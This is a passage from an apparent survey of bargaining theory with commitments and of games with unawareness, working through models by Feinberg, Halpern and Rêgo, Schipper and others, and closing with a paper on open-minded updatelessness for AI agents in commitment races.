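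The proposer has no reason to commit, because she can make any acceptable offer without a commitment and avoid its cost. The responder commits to the largest share that she would give him rather than wait. If she waits, she will be the responder in the next round and can use the same tactic. The proposer's share p therefore satisfies p = δ(1 − p), which gives p = δ/(1 + δ). The responder gets 1/(1 + δ).

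The players have swapped shares, so at δ = 0.9 the first proposer now gets 0.474 and the responder gets 0.526. These are the limits as the number of possible rounds grows and the cost of committing goes to zero. With a cost of 5%, the responder gets 0.539 and loses 0.027 of it to the cost of committing, which still leaves him more than the 0.474 he would get without committing.

The reversal is starker when there is only one round and neither side gets anything if they fail to agree. The proposer keeps everything if commitments aren't possible, but when they are, the responder demands everything and the proposer agrees.

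The responder would do better still if the players could commit only in the first round. At δ = 0.9 he would get 0.574. If the proposer turned him down, they would bargain without commitments and he would propose next. She would then get 0.474, which is worth only 0.426 to her now.

This result depends on both players knowing who will propose. If the responder had some chance of being the proposer, the other player would want to commit too. The cost of committing must also be less than 1 − δ of the share, or 10% in this example. Most importantly, the commitments must be short-lived. Miettinen and Perea contrast their model with an earlier one by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which commitments outlast a failed round and each player's only sensible commitment is to demand the whole pie.

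Pei (2025) uses the same reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. In the model, each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus according to the status quo. If they commit to incompatible shares, they get nothing.

Suppose the status quo is an even split and each player's payoff equals her share. A player who considers committing to 0.6 can instead commit to 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, she then averages 0.8 instead of 0.6, before costs. Against an opponent who has committed to more than half, she clashes 60% of the time instead of always. So a moderate demand above the status quo is never her best choice.

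Moderate demands become possible if the players bargain repeatedly and each division becomes the next status quo. Pei shows that patient players with low commitment costs then have equilibria in which both commit to half almost every time. Committing to half is mainly a defence, because a player who stayed flexible would save the cost of committing but tempt the other to take everything and make that the starting point for later rounds.

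### Paying to back down

In these models a player can't break a commitment while it lasts. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets players back down, with a penalty that grows the further they retreat from their demands. Both players announce demands. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player either sticks to hers or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they try again in the next round.

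Dutta studies equilibria in which the players never reach a point where switching to another equilibrium would benefit both. In these equilibria, they agree immediately. As the penalties for backing down become very large, the only division that remains is the Kalai proportional solution, which differs from the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. It gives the players the largest possible gains in a fixed ratio, which depends on their patience and their penalties for backing down. If payoffs equal shares, the players are equally patient, and player 1's penalty is twice player 2's, player 1 gets 2/3.

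Under the proportional rule, removing possible agreements never helps any player. With equal proportions, the 0.4 limit on player 2's share that raised player 1's share to 0.6 under the Nash solution would leave each player with 0.4. In Dutta's model, player 1 benefits instead from a larger penalty for conceding, with every agreement still available.

Chlass and Miettinen observe, in introducing an experiment, that commitment typically affects only who gets what when players know the costs and choose for themselves whether to back down. It can cause deals to fail if a player can't tell whether the other side is really bound.

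### Commitments that rarely hold

Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studies a buyer and a seller whose attempts to commit usually fail. Each names a price and may try to commit to it. With a small probability ε the attempt succeeds, and that player has to insist on her price. Otherwise she is free to insist or compromise. Each side sees that the other tried to commit but not whether the attempt succeeded. If the prices are incompatible and both insist, there is no sale. If only one insists, they trade at that player's price. If both compromise, they trade at a price between the two, the midpoint if they are equally good at haggling.

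Suppose Nora and the florist can now name any price for the van between $6,000 and $10,000, and each commitment holds 5% of the time. In equilibrium, Nora asks $8,100, the florist offers $7,900, and each compromises whenever her commitment doesn't hold. They usually trade at $8,000. They fail to trade only if both commitments hold, which happens once in 400 negotiations.

At these prices, Nora is indifferent between insisting and compromising. If she insists, she gains $2,100 when the florist's commitment fails and nothing when it holds, which averages 0.95 × $2,100 = $1,995. If she compromises, she gains $2,000 when the commitment fails and $1,900 when it holds, which also averages $1,995. The florist is in the same position. If Nora asked for more than $8,100, the florist would prefer to insist on her own price, expecting Nora to give way.

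The weak commitments also deal with the equilibrium selection problem. If commitments never held, any price from $6,000 to $10,000 could be an equilibrium. Tatur proves that if they have even a very small chance of holding, both prices must be close to the Nash solution, which here is $8,000.

If one player's commitments hold more often, a weighted version of the Nash solution applies. For example, if Nora's hold three times as often as the florist's, the price approaches $9,000 as both probabilities go to zero. Her advantage still matters when both probabilities are tiny, but this depends on how the model treats time. Tatur notes that in a model by Kambe, where a player can pretend to be stubborn over a long wait, the same three-to-one advantage has no effect in the limit.

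Being good at haggling can be a disadvantage. Suppose the commitments are equally reliable, but the florist always gets a compromise three-quarters of the way towards her own offer. The price again approaches $9,000, because compromising is so attractive to the florist that Nora can ask for more without provoking her to insist.

Tatur also considers commitments that a player can break at a random cost. If that cost is sometimes prohibitive, the outcome depends on how often it is above zero, not on its size. This version can have additional equilibria in which only one side tries to commit, but a tiny cost of haggling rules them out.

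The model explains why negotiators might announce demands that nobody expects them to keep. In one of Tatur's examples, the German metalworkers' union asked for a 5.5% raise in 2015, employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. But weak commitments alone would not easily produce a gap that wide. In the van example, the two prices are $200 apart, which is 5% of the $4,000 range of acceptable prices and equals the chance that a commitment holds. At the same ratio, wage demands 3.3 points apart would need a range of acceptable raises 66 points wide. Either the union and the employers had much firmer commitments than the model assumes, or they had other reasons to start so far apart.

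## What it means for a player to be unaware of an action

In the bargaining models above, a player who can't or won't accept a low price still knows that the price exists. Nora's nephew Sam, by contrast, asks $9,000 for her van because it has never occurred to him that he could take $7,000. To work out how he and the florist will bargain, a theorist needs a way to describe a game in which one player is unaware of some of the available actions.

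### Unawareness and similar states of mind

Logicians define awareness separately from knowledge. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) builds on a logic that Ronald Fagin and Halpern published in 1988. In this logic, a person implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every situation she considers possible. She explicitly knows it if she is also aware of it, meaning that it is in the set of statements she can entertain. In many versions, she is aware of a statement exactly when she is aware of everything it mentions.

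Sam is unaware of accepting $7,000 if he can't entertain any statement about it, including that he could accept $7,000, that he couldn't, or that Nora would be angry if he did. In a game, a player is unaware of an action if it is feasible but doesn't appear in the game she has in mind when she chooses.

An uncertain seller can ask himself whether the florist would pay $9,000, and he gets closer to an answer by ruling out possibilities. Schipper calls this learning and contrasts it with discovery, in which a player adds a possibility she hadn't conceived of before.

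Unawareness is hard to distinguish from giving something a probability of zero, since the player ignores it either way. Heifetz and colleagues show the difference with a decision maker who must choose policy 0 or policy 1. The right choice depends on whether the state of the world is 0 or 1, which only an expert can see. The expert recommends a policy. Both people lose 1 if the chosen policy doesn't match the state, and the expert loses another 10 if she recommends the wrong one.

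Suppose the decision maker is certain that the state is 0, though he can conceive of state 1. If the expert recommends policy 1, he concludes that the state must be 1 after all, because she wouldn't give up 10 to mislead him, and he chooses policy 1. A decision maker who has never conceived of state 1 can't reason this way. As far as he can tell, the expert has given up 10 for nothing, so he decides she is irrational and sticks with policy 0.

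The surprise might also make him think of a new state, but not necessarily the right one. He might imagine one in which the expert's interests conflict with his, and choose policy 0 for that reason. The certain decision maker and the unaware one would act alike before the recommendation arrives, and would differ only when something happens that neither expected.

Unawareness also differs from inattention and strategic ignorance. If Sam knows that buyers haggle but is busy answering questions about the mileage, the low price is still in his model, and he could consider it if he stopped to think. Strategic ignorance is a decision not to learn a fact. If the florist emails Nora her highest price and Nora deletes the email unread, Nora still knows which question it would have answered. Similarly, in DiGiovanni's model, an agent that closes a channel to avoid hearing the other side's demand knows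 that there may be one. If Sam is unaware of the low price, he can't decide to stay unaware of it, because he would have to think of it to make the decision.

A player can still know that there are actions he is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of treatments that he himself has never thought of, but he can't name one, because to name it he would have to be aware of it.

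### Why Nash equilibrium does not apply

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a game between two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann moves first. She can go down, which ends the game, or across, which gives Ben the same choice between down and across.

| Moves | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down | 1 | 1 |
| Ann goes across, Ben goes across | 0 | 2 |
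| Ann goes across, Ben goes down | 2 | 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Ann goes across and Ben goes down, which gives Ann 2 and Ben 3. But if Ann doesn't realize that Ben can go down, she expects a payoff of 0 from going across. She therefore goes down, and each of them gets 1.

Ann can't expect Ben to go down, because she can't conceive of it. So we can't predict what she will do from the fact that across is her best response to down.

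Unawareness also creates a problem for the idea of a strategy. In an ordinary game, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might face. A player who may become aware of new moves can't plan for this, since she doesn't know there is anything to plan for.

### Feinberg's family of games

In *Games with Unawareness*, Yossi Feinberg replaces the single game with a family of ordinary games. One describes the situation as it is. Others describe it as Sam sees it, as the florist sees it, as Sam thinks the florist sees it, and so on for every chain of players.

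In the van game, for example, Sam can write either price, but he sees a game in which he can only write $9,000. If the florist knows this, she sees the full game and knows that Sam sees only the smaller one.

The games in the family have to fit together, and Feinberg imposes four conditions to make sure they do:

1. Sam considers another person's view if and only if that person is a player in the game as Sam sees it.
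2. Anything that Sam thinks the florist has in mind, he has in mind too. He can't think "she knows I could take $7,000" without thinking of taking $7,000.
3. Sam's idea of how the florist sees the game is the same as his idea of how she sees her own view of it.
4. If a view leaves out a player, its payoffs must be ones that the fuller game would give for some action of the missing player.

People can still misjudge each other under these conditions. The florist may think that Sam sees both prices when he sees only one. Sam can in turn be wrong about what she thinks he thinks, and so on. Feinberg constructs a game with infinitely many different views, although one player has only three actions and the other two have one each. The number of views is always finite if nobody mistakenly thinks another player is aware of something.

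An extended Nash equilibrium assigns a strategy to every player in every view. Each player's strategy must be a best response, in the game as she sees it, to the strategies she expects from the others given how she thinks they see the game. Two views that are the same, including everything in them about other players' views, must have the same strategies. Feinberg proves that such an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of players and actions are finite.

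If the florist knows that Sam sees only one price, she expects him to ask $9,000 and offers $9,000. This is the only extended equilibrium. If she wrongly thinks that he sees both prices, she believes she is in the ordinary van game, where it is also an equilibrium for both to write $7,000. She may then offer $7,000 while Sam asks $9,000, and there is no sale.

### Translating unawareness into incomplete information

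Game theorists could already model players who disagree about the game by using games of incomplete information. In these games, each player has a type, which determines her beliefs about the payoffs and the other players' types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every player, whatever her type, plays a best response given her beliefs.

Feinberg shows how to translate any one-shot game with unawareness into a game of this kind. Each view becomes a separate type that is certain the game is the one in that view. An action missing from the view stays in the game, but with a payoff so bad that this type would never choose it.

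The translation keeps the structure of the game but allows more equilibrium outcomes. The Bayesian equilibria match the outcomes that meet Feinberg's best-response condition. Extended Nash equilibria must meet that condition and also assign the same strategies to identical views.

The van game shows what this rules out, even when both players are aware of everything. Suppose Sam asks $9,000 because he expects an offer of $9,000, while the florist offers $7,000 because she expects him to ask $7,000. Each is playing a best response to what they expect the other to do. In the translated game, the real florist and the florist Sam imagines are different types, so they can make different offers, and this failed sale is an equilibrium. It is not an extended Nash equilibrium, which requires the two florists to make the same offer because they see the same game.

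The narrower prediction depends on assuming that people who see the same game expect the same play. Ordinary Nash equilibrium relies on the same assumption, which is a strong one in bargaining because of the equilibrium selection problem.

Feinberg's translation is consistent with the example of the expert. In a one-shot game, nothing can surprise a player before she chooses, so an action she hasn't thought of can be modeled as one with a terrible payoff. In a game with several moves, it matters whether a surprised player can fall back on a possibility she had dismissed. Feinberg also notes that the translation is harder for games played over time.

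### Halpern and Rêgo's map between games

Halpern and Rêgo start from a game tree and label each decision point with the sequences of moves that the player there is aware of. They call the result an augmented game, which can also include chance moves that determine who is aware of what. A game with awareness consists of a collection of augmented games, one of which is the true description, and a map. For each decision point in each game, the map gives the game the player there believes she is in and the positions in it where she thinks she might be.

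Suppose Ann and Ben are both aware of every move, but Ann thinks there is a probability p that Ben doesn't know he can go down. Three games are needed to describe this:

- The true game is the one in the table above.
- Ann believes she is in a second game, which begins with a chance move that makes Ben unaware with probability p. She doesn't see the result.
- The unaware Ben whom she imagines believes he is in a third game, where he can only go across and Ann doesn't know of any other move for him either.

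The map takes Ann from her decision point in the true game to the second game, and the unaware Ben from the second game to the third. It leaves the real Ben in the true game.

A generalized Nash equilibrium gives each player a separate strategy for each game the player might believe is being played, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. Here, an aware Ben goes down, because he prefers 3 to 2, and an unaware Ben goes across. Ann therefore expects 2(1 − p) from going across and 1 from going down. If p is 0.4, she expects 1.2 from going across, so she does. If p is 0.6, she expects only 0.8, so she goes down and each gets 1, even though both know every move and would get more if she went across.

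For any value of p, there is another equilibrium in which Ben would go across even if he were aware of both moves. Ann therefore goes down, so Ben never has to act on his plan. The plan is like a threat that a player wouldn't want to carry out, and subgame perfection would rule out this equilibrium.

Halpern and Rêgo treat Ann before a discovery and Ann after it as two different players. Before the discovery, she can't prepare for a change she doesn't expect, and afterward she can't take back what she has already done. Treating them separately also lets Halpern and Rêgo prove that an equilibrium always exists. They combine all the games into one large ordinary game, in which chance first picks which of the games is played and each version of each player is a separate player. Its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the generalized equilibria of the original.

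Halpern and Rêgo also extend the model to players who suspect that they are missing something. Suppose Ann doesn't know that Ben can go down, but she feels sure he can do something besides going across. She adds a "virtual move" for him to her tree, with a guess about what it would lead to. If she guesses that it would give her 1.5 and Ben more than 2, she goes across. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. They suggest that in war, a side that suspects its enemy has some unknown technology might be more willing to make peace.

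### Ordered trees and rationalizability

The framework of Heifetz and colleagues is simpler. It starts with one game tree that contains every physically possible move, and makes smaller trees by cutting off branches. One tree ranks below another if the second contains all the positions in the first. The order is only partial, because each of two trees may contain a move that the other lacks. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) applies this framework with exactly one tree for each level of awareness.

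In an ordinary game, a player's information set is the set of positions she might be at, given what she has seen, and it always includes her true position. In a game with unawareness, it can lie in a smaller tree. If Sam is at a position in the full tree where he could accept $7,000, his information set is in a tree without that branch. The florist can see the full tree and work out which tree Sam has in mind. Her information set includes all of this, so the model doesn't have to list separately what each player thinks the other has in mind, and so on, which Feinberg's model does.

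Players never forget moves they were aware of, so their awareness can only grow as the game goes on. But a player doesn't expect hers to grow, because her idea of how she will see the game later includes only what she can conceive of now.

Heifetz and colleagues use a version of rationalizability, which eliminates strategies in rounds, instead of looking for an equilibrium. The first round removes any strategy that no beliefs about the other players could justify. In the second, each player assumes that the others are using strategies that survived the first, as long as those strategies are consistent with what she has seen them do. This may rule out more strategies, and the rounds continue until no more can be removed. Each player always has at least one strategy left.

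If Ann and Ben are aware of everything and know this about each other, the first round removes every strategy in which Ben goes across. The second round then leaves only strategies in which Ann goes across. The procedure therefore rules out the equilibrium in which Ann goes down because Ben plans to go across.

Heifetz and colleagues chose this approach partly because an equilibrium usually represents a habit or an agreement, and the players have neither when one of them has just found out that she misunderstood the game. The researchers also want players to draw conclusions from what they are told. If the florist asks Sam whether he would take $7,000, he should ask himself why she brought it up rather than treat the new idea as an accident.

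Schipper (2011) points out in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* that rationalizability allows some careless behaviour. A player may tell her opponent about an action that would hurt her badly because she believes he won't take it. A stricter version, prudent rationalizability, prevents this by making players cautious about what others might do. Schipper shows that both versions can be found by eliminating dominated strategies. However, if a strategy is eliminated in a smaller game, any strategy in the larger games that includes it must also be eliminated, because players who see more know that their unaware opponent won't use it.

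### How play reveals missing actions

All three frameworks can predict what players will do the first time they meet, but that meeting may change how the players see the game.

An example from Schipper's work on discovery can be told with an owner and a contractor. The owner can do a job herself or hand it over to the contractor. She knows of two actions he might take, and either would leave her better off than doing the job herself, so she hands it over. But he has a third action that she is unaware of, and it is better for him than the other two whatever happens. He takes it and gets 10, and she gets nothing.

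Every solution concept that Schipper considers predicts this outcome. He argues that it still shouldn't count as an equilibrium, because it can't happen twice. The owner made her choice without knowing about the third action, but that choice revealed the action to her, so next time she will do the job herself.

Schipper models this kind of learning with a "discovered version" of the game. It has the same players, moves and payoffs as before, but each player starts out aware of everything she had come across by the end of the previous round. Playing this version may lead to more discoveries. Because players never lose awareness and there are only finitely many moves to discover, the process eventually reaches what Schipper calls a self-confirming game, in which play no longer changes how any player sees the game.

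In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's awareness stays the same during the game, each player chooses well given her beliefs, and nothing she sees contradicts those beliefs. The owner's first game has no such equilibrium, because any sensible play makes her aware of the third action. Schipper proves that if players use rationalizable strategies throughout, they can always reach a game that has one.

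He assumes that the same players meet in every round and care only about the current one, so nobody hides or reveals an action to influence later rounds. He also assumes that players immediately understand what a newly discovered outcome is worth to them. He admits this can be unrealistic. Röntgen, for example, didn't realize at once that X-rays were harmful.

### When differences in awareness persist

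Players' discoveries don't always reveal the whole game to everyone. In Schipper's second example, the owner also has an action that the contractor doesn't know about. She can use it only if he first takes one of his ordinary actions, and it would lead to the best outcome for both of them.

At first, each player is unaware of one of the other's actions. The contractor takes his third action because it looks best to him, and the owner discovers it. Since he didn't take the ordinary action, she never gets to use the action he is unaware of, so he doesn't discover it. From then on, she sees the whole game and knows that he doesn't. She expects him to take his third action again, so she does the job herself, and nothing that happens afterwards can correct his view.

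A single mistake can determine which player stays unaware. If the contractor had taken the ordinary action by mistake in the first round, the owner would have used her extra action and the contractor would have discovered it. He would then have had no reason to take his third action, so she would have remained unaware of it.

The owner would like to tell the contractor about her action because both would gain, but in this game she has no way to do so. In other games, nobody has a reason to mention the missing action. For example, if it is strictly dominated, it may never be mentioned.

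### What keeps a restricted view stable

Sam's view can last from one sale to the next only if nothing he sees during or after a sale suggests a lower price. This would be true if every buyer either paid $9,000 or left without a word. His results must also fit his beliefs. If he is sure the van will sell at $9,000 and nobody buys it, he may not discover the lower price, but he will have to change his beliefs.

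Whether a player stays unaware of an option also depends on what the people who know about it can say and what they would gain by saying it. The florist can undo Sam's restriction with one question, which could save her $2,000. So his view is stable only if she can't reach him, hasn't thought of a lower price either, or has some reason not to mention it. Schipper proves that a self-confirming equilibrium always exists if all players are unaware of the same things and stay that way throughout the game.

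Finally, Sam must have no reason to go looking for what he is missing. Heifetz and colleagues describe a doctoral student who can think of only two dissertation topics. His professor suggests a book, and the student expects to find something useful in it, though he can't say what. He reads it and discovers two more topics, one better than either of his own. Likewise, if Sam suspected that experienced sellers know something he doesn't, he could learn about haggling with one phone call to Nora.

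## When unawareness of an option helps a player and when it is exploited

A player can remain unaware of an option for years, and this may help or hurt him depending on how the other player responds. In one example in *Games with Unawareness*, both players do better if one of them is unaware of one of her own actions.

### A game that is better without one action

This is the game in which Alice has a third action, a3, that she wrongly thinks is secret. Her payoffs come first.

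| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alice plays a2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Alice plays a3 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both players would like to end up at a1 and b2, with 3 each. But if Bob plays b2, Alice would rather play a3 and get 4. The only equilibrium is a2 with b1, which gives them 2 each.

Eliminating dominated strategies gives the same result, (a2, b1). If Alice plays a2 a quarter of the time and a3 otherwise, she averages 1.25, 3.5 or 0.5 against b1, b2 and b3 respectively. Playing a1 would give her 0, 3 or 0, so a1 is dominated. Once a1 is eliminated, an even mix of b1 and b3 is better for Bob than b2, so b2 is eliminated too. Alice then prefers a2 to a3 against both b1 and b3, and Bob's best response to a2 is b1.

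Now suppose a3 is missing from Alice's model and Bob knows this. In the two rows she can see, a1 with b2 is an equilibrium. Bob sees all three rows but has no reason to play anything else, so each gets 3. He also has no reason to tell her about a3, because he would get only 2 in the full game.

The better result is now possible but not certain. In the smaller game, a2 with b1 is still an equilibrium, and so is a third outcome in which both players randomize and each expects 2. Alice can guarantee herself 2 by playing a2. If she plays a1, she gets 3 when Bob plays b2 and nothing otherwise, so a1 is better only if she thinks the chance of b2 is more than two-thirds. Because she is unaware of a3, Bob no longer has to fear it, but she may still doubt that he will play b2.

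The result also depends on what each player thinks the other is aware of. In the table below, every row after the first assumes that Alice expects b2. If she expected b1, she would play a2 and each would get 2.

| Who sees a3 | Play | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both see it, and both know this | a2, b1 | 2, 2 |
| Alice doesn't see it, and Bob knows this | a1, b2 | 3, 3 |
| Alice doesn't see it, but Bob thinks they both do | a1, b1 | 0, 2 |
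| Alice sees it, and Bob has never thought of it | a3, b2 | 4, 0 |
| Both see it, but Alice thinks Bob doesn't, and he knows this | a3, b3 | 0, 1 |

Feinberg works out the first and last rows, and the same reasoning gives the others. Alice is as unaware in the third row as in the second, but she gets nothing because Bob is guarding against an action she would never have taken. If she had been aware of a3 too, she would have played a2 and got 2.

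The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Nobody plays a3 in the equilibrium of the full game, so a newcomer who studied past games would not see it. Alice can therefore reasonably assume that Bob, who is new, doesn't know about a3, but a more experienced player may have told him.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

A false belief that the other player is unaware of something can also help both sides. Feinberg's example is a prisoner's dilemma that Alice and Bob play ten times, with these payoffs in each round:

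| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both players know they can defect, but each thinks the other is unaware of that option. Each also expects that a single defection would make both aware of the whole game, and that both would then defect until the end.

So Alice expects Bob to keep cooperating until she defects. If she first defects in round k, she expects 2 for each earlier round, 3 for round k and nothing after that, for a total of 2k + 1. This is largest, at 21, when she waits until round ten. She therefore cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, and Bob does the same. Each is surprised by the other's defection, gets nothing in that round and finishes with 18. If they had known from the start that they both saw the whole game, they would have defected throughout and got nothing.

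Both players in this example are aware of every option, and each cooperates to avoid making the other think of defecting. Alice's false belief about a3 hurt her because that game had only one round, so she had no reason to hold back.

Cooperation ends sooner if the players understand each other better. Suppose Alice realizes that Bob knows about defection, but thinks he believes she is unaware of it, and Bob thinks the same about Alice. Alice then expects Bob to defect in round ten, so she defects in round nine, expecting a total of 19 instead of 18. Bob does the same, and each finishes with 16. After the ten rounds, neither can still believe that the other is unaware, so they would both defect from the start in a rematch.

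A small chance of real unawareness can also lead to cooperation, a result Halpern and Rêgo credit to a 2004 paper by Feinberg. For a rough calculation, suppose Bob is unaware of defection with probability q, and defects at once if he is aware of it. If Alice defects in round one, she gets 3 from an unaware Bob and nothing from an aware one. If she waits until round ten, unless he defects first, she gets 21 from an unaware Bob and loses 1 to an aware one. Waiting is better if q is more than 1/19, or about 5%. Above that level, it can't be an equilibrium for aware players to defect from the start. With a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to 1/199.

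### Keeping quiet at the other player's expense

In the concert game of Heifetz and colleagues, the player who doesn't know about the Mozart concert does badly. Here are the full payoffs, with hers first:

| | He goes to Bach | He goes to Stravinsky | He goes to Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| She goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| She goes to Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

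If she tells him about Mozart, he will go there whatever he expects her to do, so she will go too, and he gets 6 and she gets 2. If she says nothing and they both go to Bach, he gets 1 and she gets 3, which is 5 less for him and 1 more for her.

She is also taking a risk, because he may choose Stravinsky. Saying nothing is better for her only if she thinks the chance of him going to Bach is more than two-thirds. If they both end up at Stravinsky, she gets 1 and he gets 3, and both would have been better off if she had told him.

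In a variant by Schipper, the payoffs are different and Rowena no longer has to guess where Colin will go. As long as he doesn't know about Mozart, Bach is his only sensible choice. Rowena can work this out, so she says nothing, lets him go to Bach and goes to Mozart by herself.

Feinberg gives a business example in which silence reduces the two sides' total gain. A baker has agreed to deliver goods to a coffee shop on Monday for 5. They cost her 4 and are worth 7 to the shop's owner, so she gains 1 and he gains 2. If she delivers on Tuesday, the goods cost her only 2 but are worth 3 to him, and he pays 2, so she gains nothing and he gains 1. However, under the contract, he has to pay the full 5 on Tuesday if something unforeseen prevents a Monday delivery.

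Early on Monday, the owner drives past unexpected road works, which the baker can't see from her side of town. He thinks a delivery now has a 50% chance of arriving too late, which would ruin the goods. If he calls her, she will use the exception and deliver on Tuesday, so she will gain 3 and he will lose 2. If he doesn't call, she will set out as usual. Half the time she will get through, and she will gain 1 and he will gain 2. The other half, she will have to bake everything again for a total cost of 6, and she will lose 1 and he will lose 2. Without the call, each therefore averages zero. The owner doesn't call, which leaves him 2 better off on average, and her 3 worse off, than if he had.

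His plan fails if someone else tells her. In another version, one of the baker's employees lives near the road works and gets a small benefit from texting her about them. The owner is unaware of this employee, so he keeps quiet and expects his goods on Monday. The baker reads the text, delivers on Tuesday and charges him 5. Feinberg remarks that she might do even better in some versions of the game, because she now knows that he knew about the road works and didn't call.

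Halpern and Rêgo mention companies that count on customers not knowing they can complain. Heifetz and colleagues cite a model by Filiz-Ozbay in which an insurer doesn't always tell a customer about every event that matters to the policy. Competition can give players who know more a reason to speak up. Heifetz and colleagues also describe Schipper and Woo's model of election campaigns, in which candidates know about issues that voters have never thought of. When candidates compete, the election turns out as if voters were aware of every issue, but this result doesn't hold without competition.

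### When a missing option helps

A player can gain from being unaware of an option only if it is missing from her own model. If Alice is aware of a3 but thinks that Bob isn't, she will want to use it. Bob also has to know that Alice is unaware of a3, or he will guard against it by playing b1.

The player who knows about the option must also do better by leaving the other player unaware than by telling her, though the benefit need not be a higher payoff from the game itself. Nielsen and Sebald describe a student, Ann, who could go to Bob's party if she took her exam on a later date. Bob doesn't know about the later date, so he doesn't expect her. Ann would rather get the exam over with, and she has a reason not to mention the later date, because she would feel guilty if she raised his hopes and then let him down. If she cared only about her own payoff, it would make no difference to her whether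 he knew.

Finally, play must not reveal the option. When Alice plays a1 and Bob plays b2, she gets the 3 she expected, so they could repeat the game many times without her discovering a3. In *Awareness as an Equilibrium Notion*, Čopič and Galeotti include a similar requirement in their definition of equilibrium, that people's strategies be consistent with what they are aware of. Schipper suspects that most real situations settle down with somebody still unaware of something.

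But the baker meets all of these conditions and still loses. She really is unaware of the road works, the owner knows it, he does better by not calling, and nothing reveals the road works before she sets out. Alice gains because her unawareness leads Bob to switch from b1 to b2. The owner does nothing for the baker in return. In the concert game, the woman switches from Mozart to Bach, which is worse for the man. So the last of Schelling's four premises applies here too. The counterpart's response has to change in the player's favour, and by enough to make up for the option she has lost.

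This makes unawareness a poor tool for haggling over a price. As long as the florist buys Nora's van either way, every extra dollar Sam gets comes from the florist, so she has a reason to mention a lower price. More generally, when the counterpart can speak freely and foresee the effect of speaking, a gap that helps the unaware player will last only if the counterpart does at least as well with it as without it. Alice's gap meets this condition because Bob also prefers 3 to 2. The locked reserve price in Nora's auction doesn't have to meet it, because the florist can't unlock the price by talking.

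A principal also can't tell whether a gap is harmless from the counterpart's silence about it. The coffee shop owner keeps quiet, as Bob does, but the owner's silence hurts the other player instead of helping her.

### Who can choose unawareness

Alice would gain by being unaware of a3, but she can't choose to be, just as Sam can't choose to stay unaware of the low price. She has to be aware of a3 to compare the game with it to the game without it, and she can't then make herself unaware of it again.

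If she can give up a3 where Bob can see it, she doesn't need to be unaware of it. Removing the action makes the same better equilibrium possible, and she can do it knowing why. Unawareness matters more for players who can't bind themselves this way.

Somebody who sees the whole game can have it played by a player who doesn't. Nora knows all about haggling, and she can send Sam to sell the van instead of a friend who used to sell cars. Similarly, the designer of a software agent can leave an action out of the agent's model.

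This is hard to do because the florist has to learn that Sam has never thought of a lower price, without Sam learning that a lower price is possible. If Nora explains this to the florist in front of Sam, he learns it too. Nora is still aware of the lower price, so the florist may skip Sam and call her.

A player can also avoid learning something without knowing what it is. The doctoral student who expected to find "something" useful in a book could have left it unread. But he would have had to guess whether to read it, and he could easily have guessed wrong, since the book contained a better topic than either of his own. Halpern and Rêgo point out that someone who suspects she is unaware of some moves may put off a decision in case she learns of them.

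A player in a race to commit may not have time to wait. She then has to choose a plan using only the possibilities she can think of, and she may later discover one that would have changed her mind.

### Commitments made before awareness grows

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had not considered. They worry about advanced AI systems that commit early to get ahead of others. Such a system might never have considered, for example, that the other side could have a different view of what is fair.

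An "updateless" agent follows the plan that looked best at the start, even if later observations make another action look better. Other agents who know this have a reason to give way, which gives the updateless agent an advantage in a commitment race.

Their example is a game of Chicken between a driver, here called Ida, and Max, who can predict her perfectly. Max moves first, and Ida sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to dare whatever he does, he foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1, so the first plan is better for her.

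However, Max may be a "crazy" type who dares whatever Ida plans. This type need not be irrational. He might prefer a crash to swerving, or have committed himself for reasons of fairness that Ida hasn't thought of. If Max is crazy with probability p, Ida gets an average of −10p by always daring. If she plans to swerve when he dares, both types dare and she gets −1. So she should plan to swerve if p is more than 1/10.

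Now suppose Ida has never thought of the crazy type, and she plans to dare. Then she sees Max dare. This couldn't happen in her model, so it makes her think of the crazy type. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have assigned to the crazy type at the outset if she had thought of him. She then follows the plan that would have been best with that probability.

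In doing this, she doesn't treat Max's daring as evidence about his type. If she decides that the probability should have been 50%, always daring would have given her −5 on average, so she swerves. If she decides on 5%, always daring would have given her −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares even though his car is coming straight at her.

A normal Max can exploit an open-minded Ida. If he can foresee that daring will make her think of the crazy type and swerve, he dares. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Ida would have got 0 against him. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that changes its plan only when the change wouldn't make it exploitable. In this game, such an agent always dares, so it crashes into every crazy driver.

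Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal according to its revised starting probabilities. They prefer an agent that is optimal but sometimes exploitable. If the revised probability of the crazy type is 1/2, the optimal agent gets −1, and the unexploitable one gets −5 on average.

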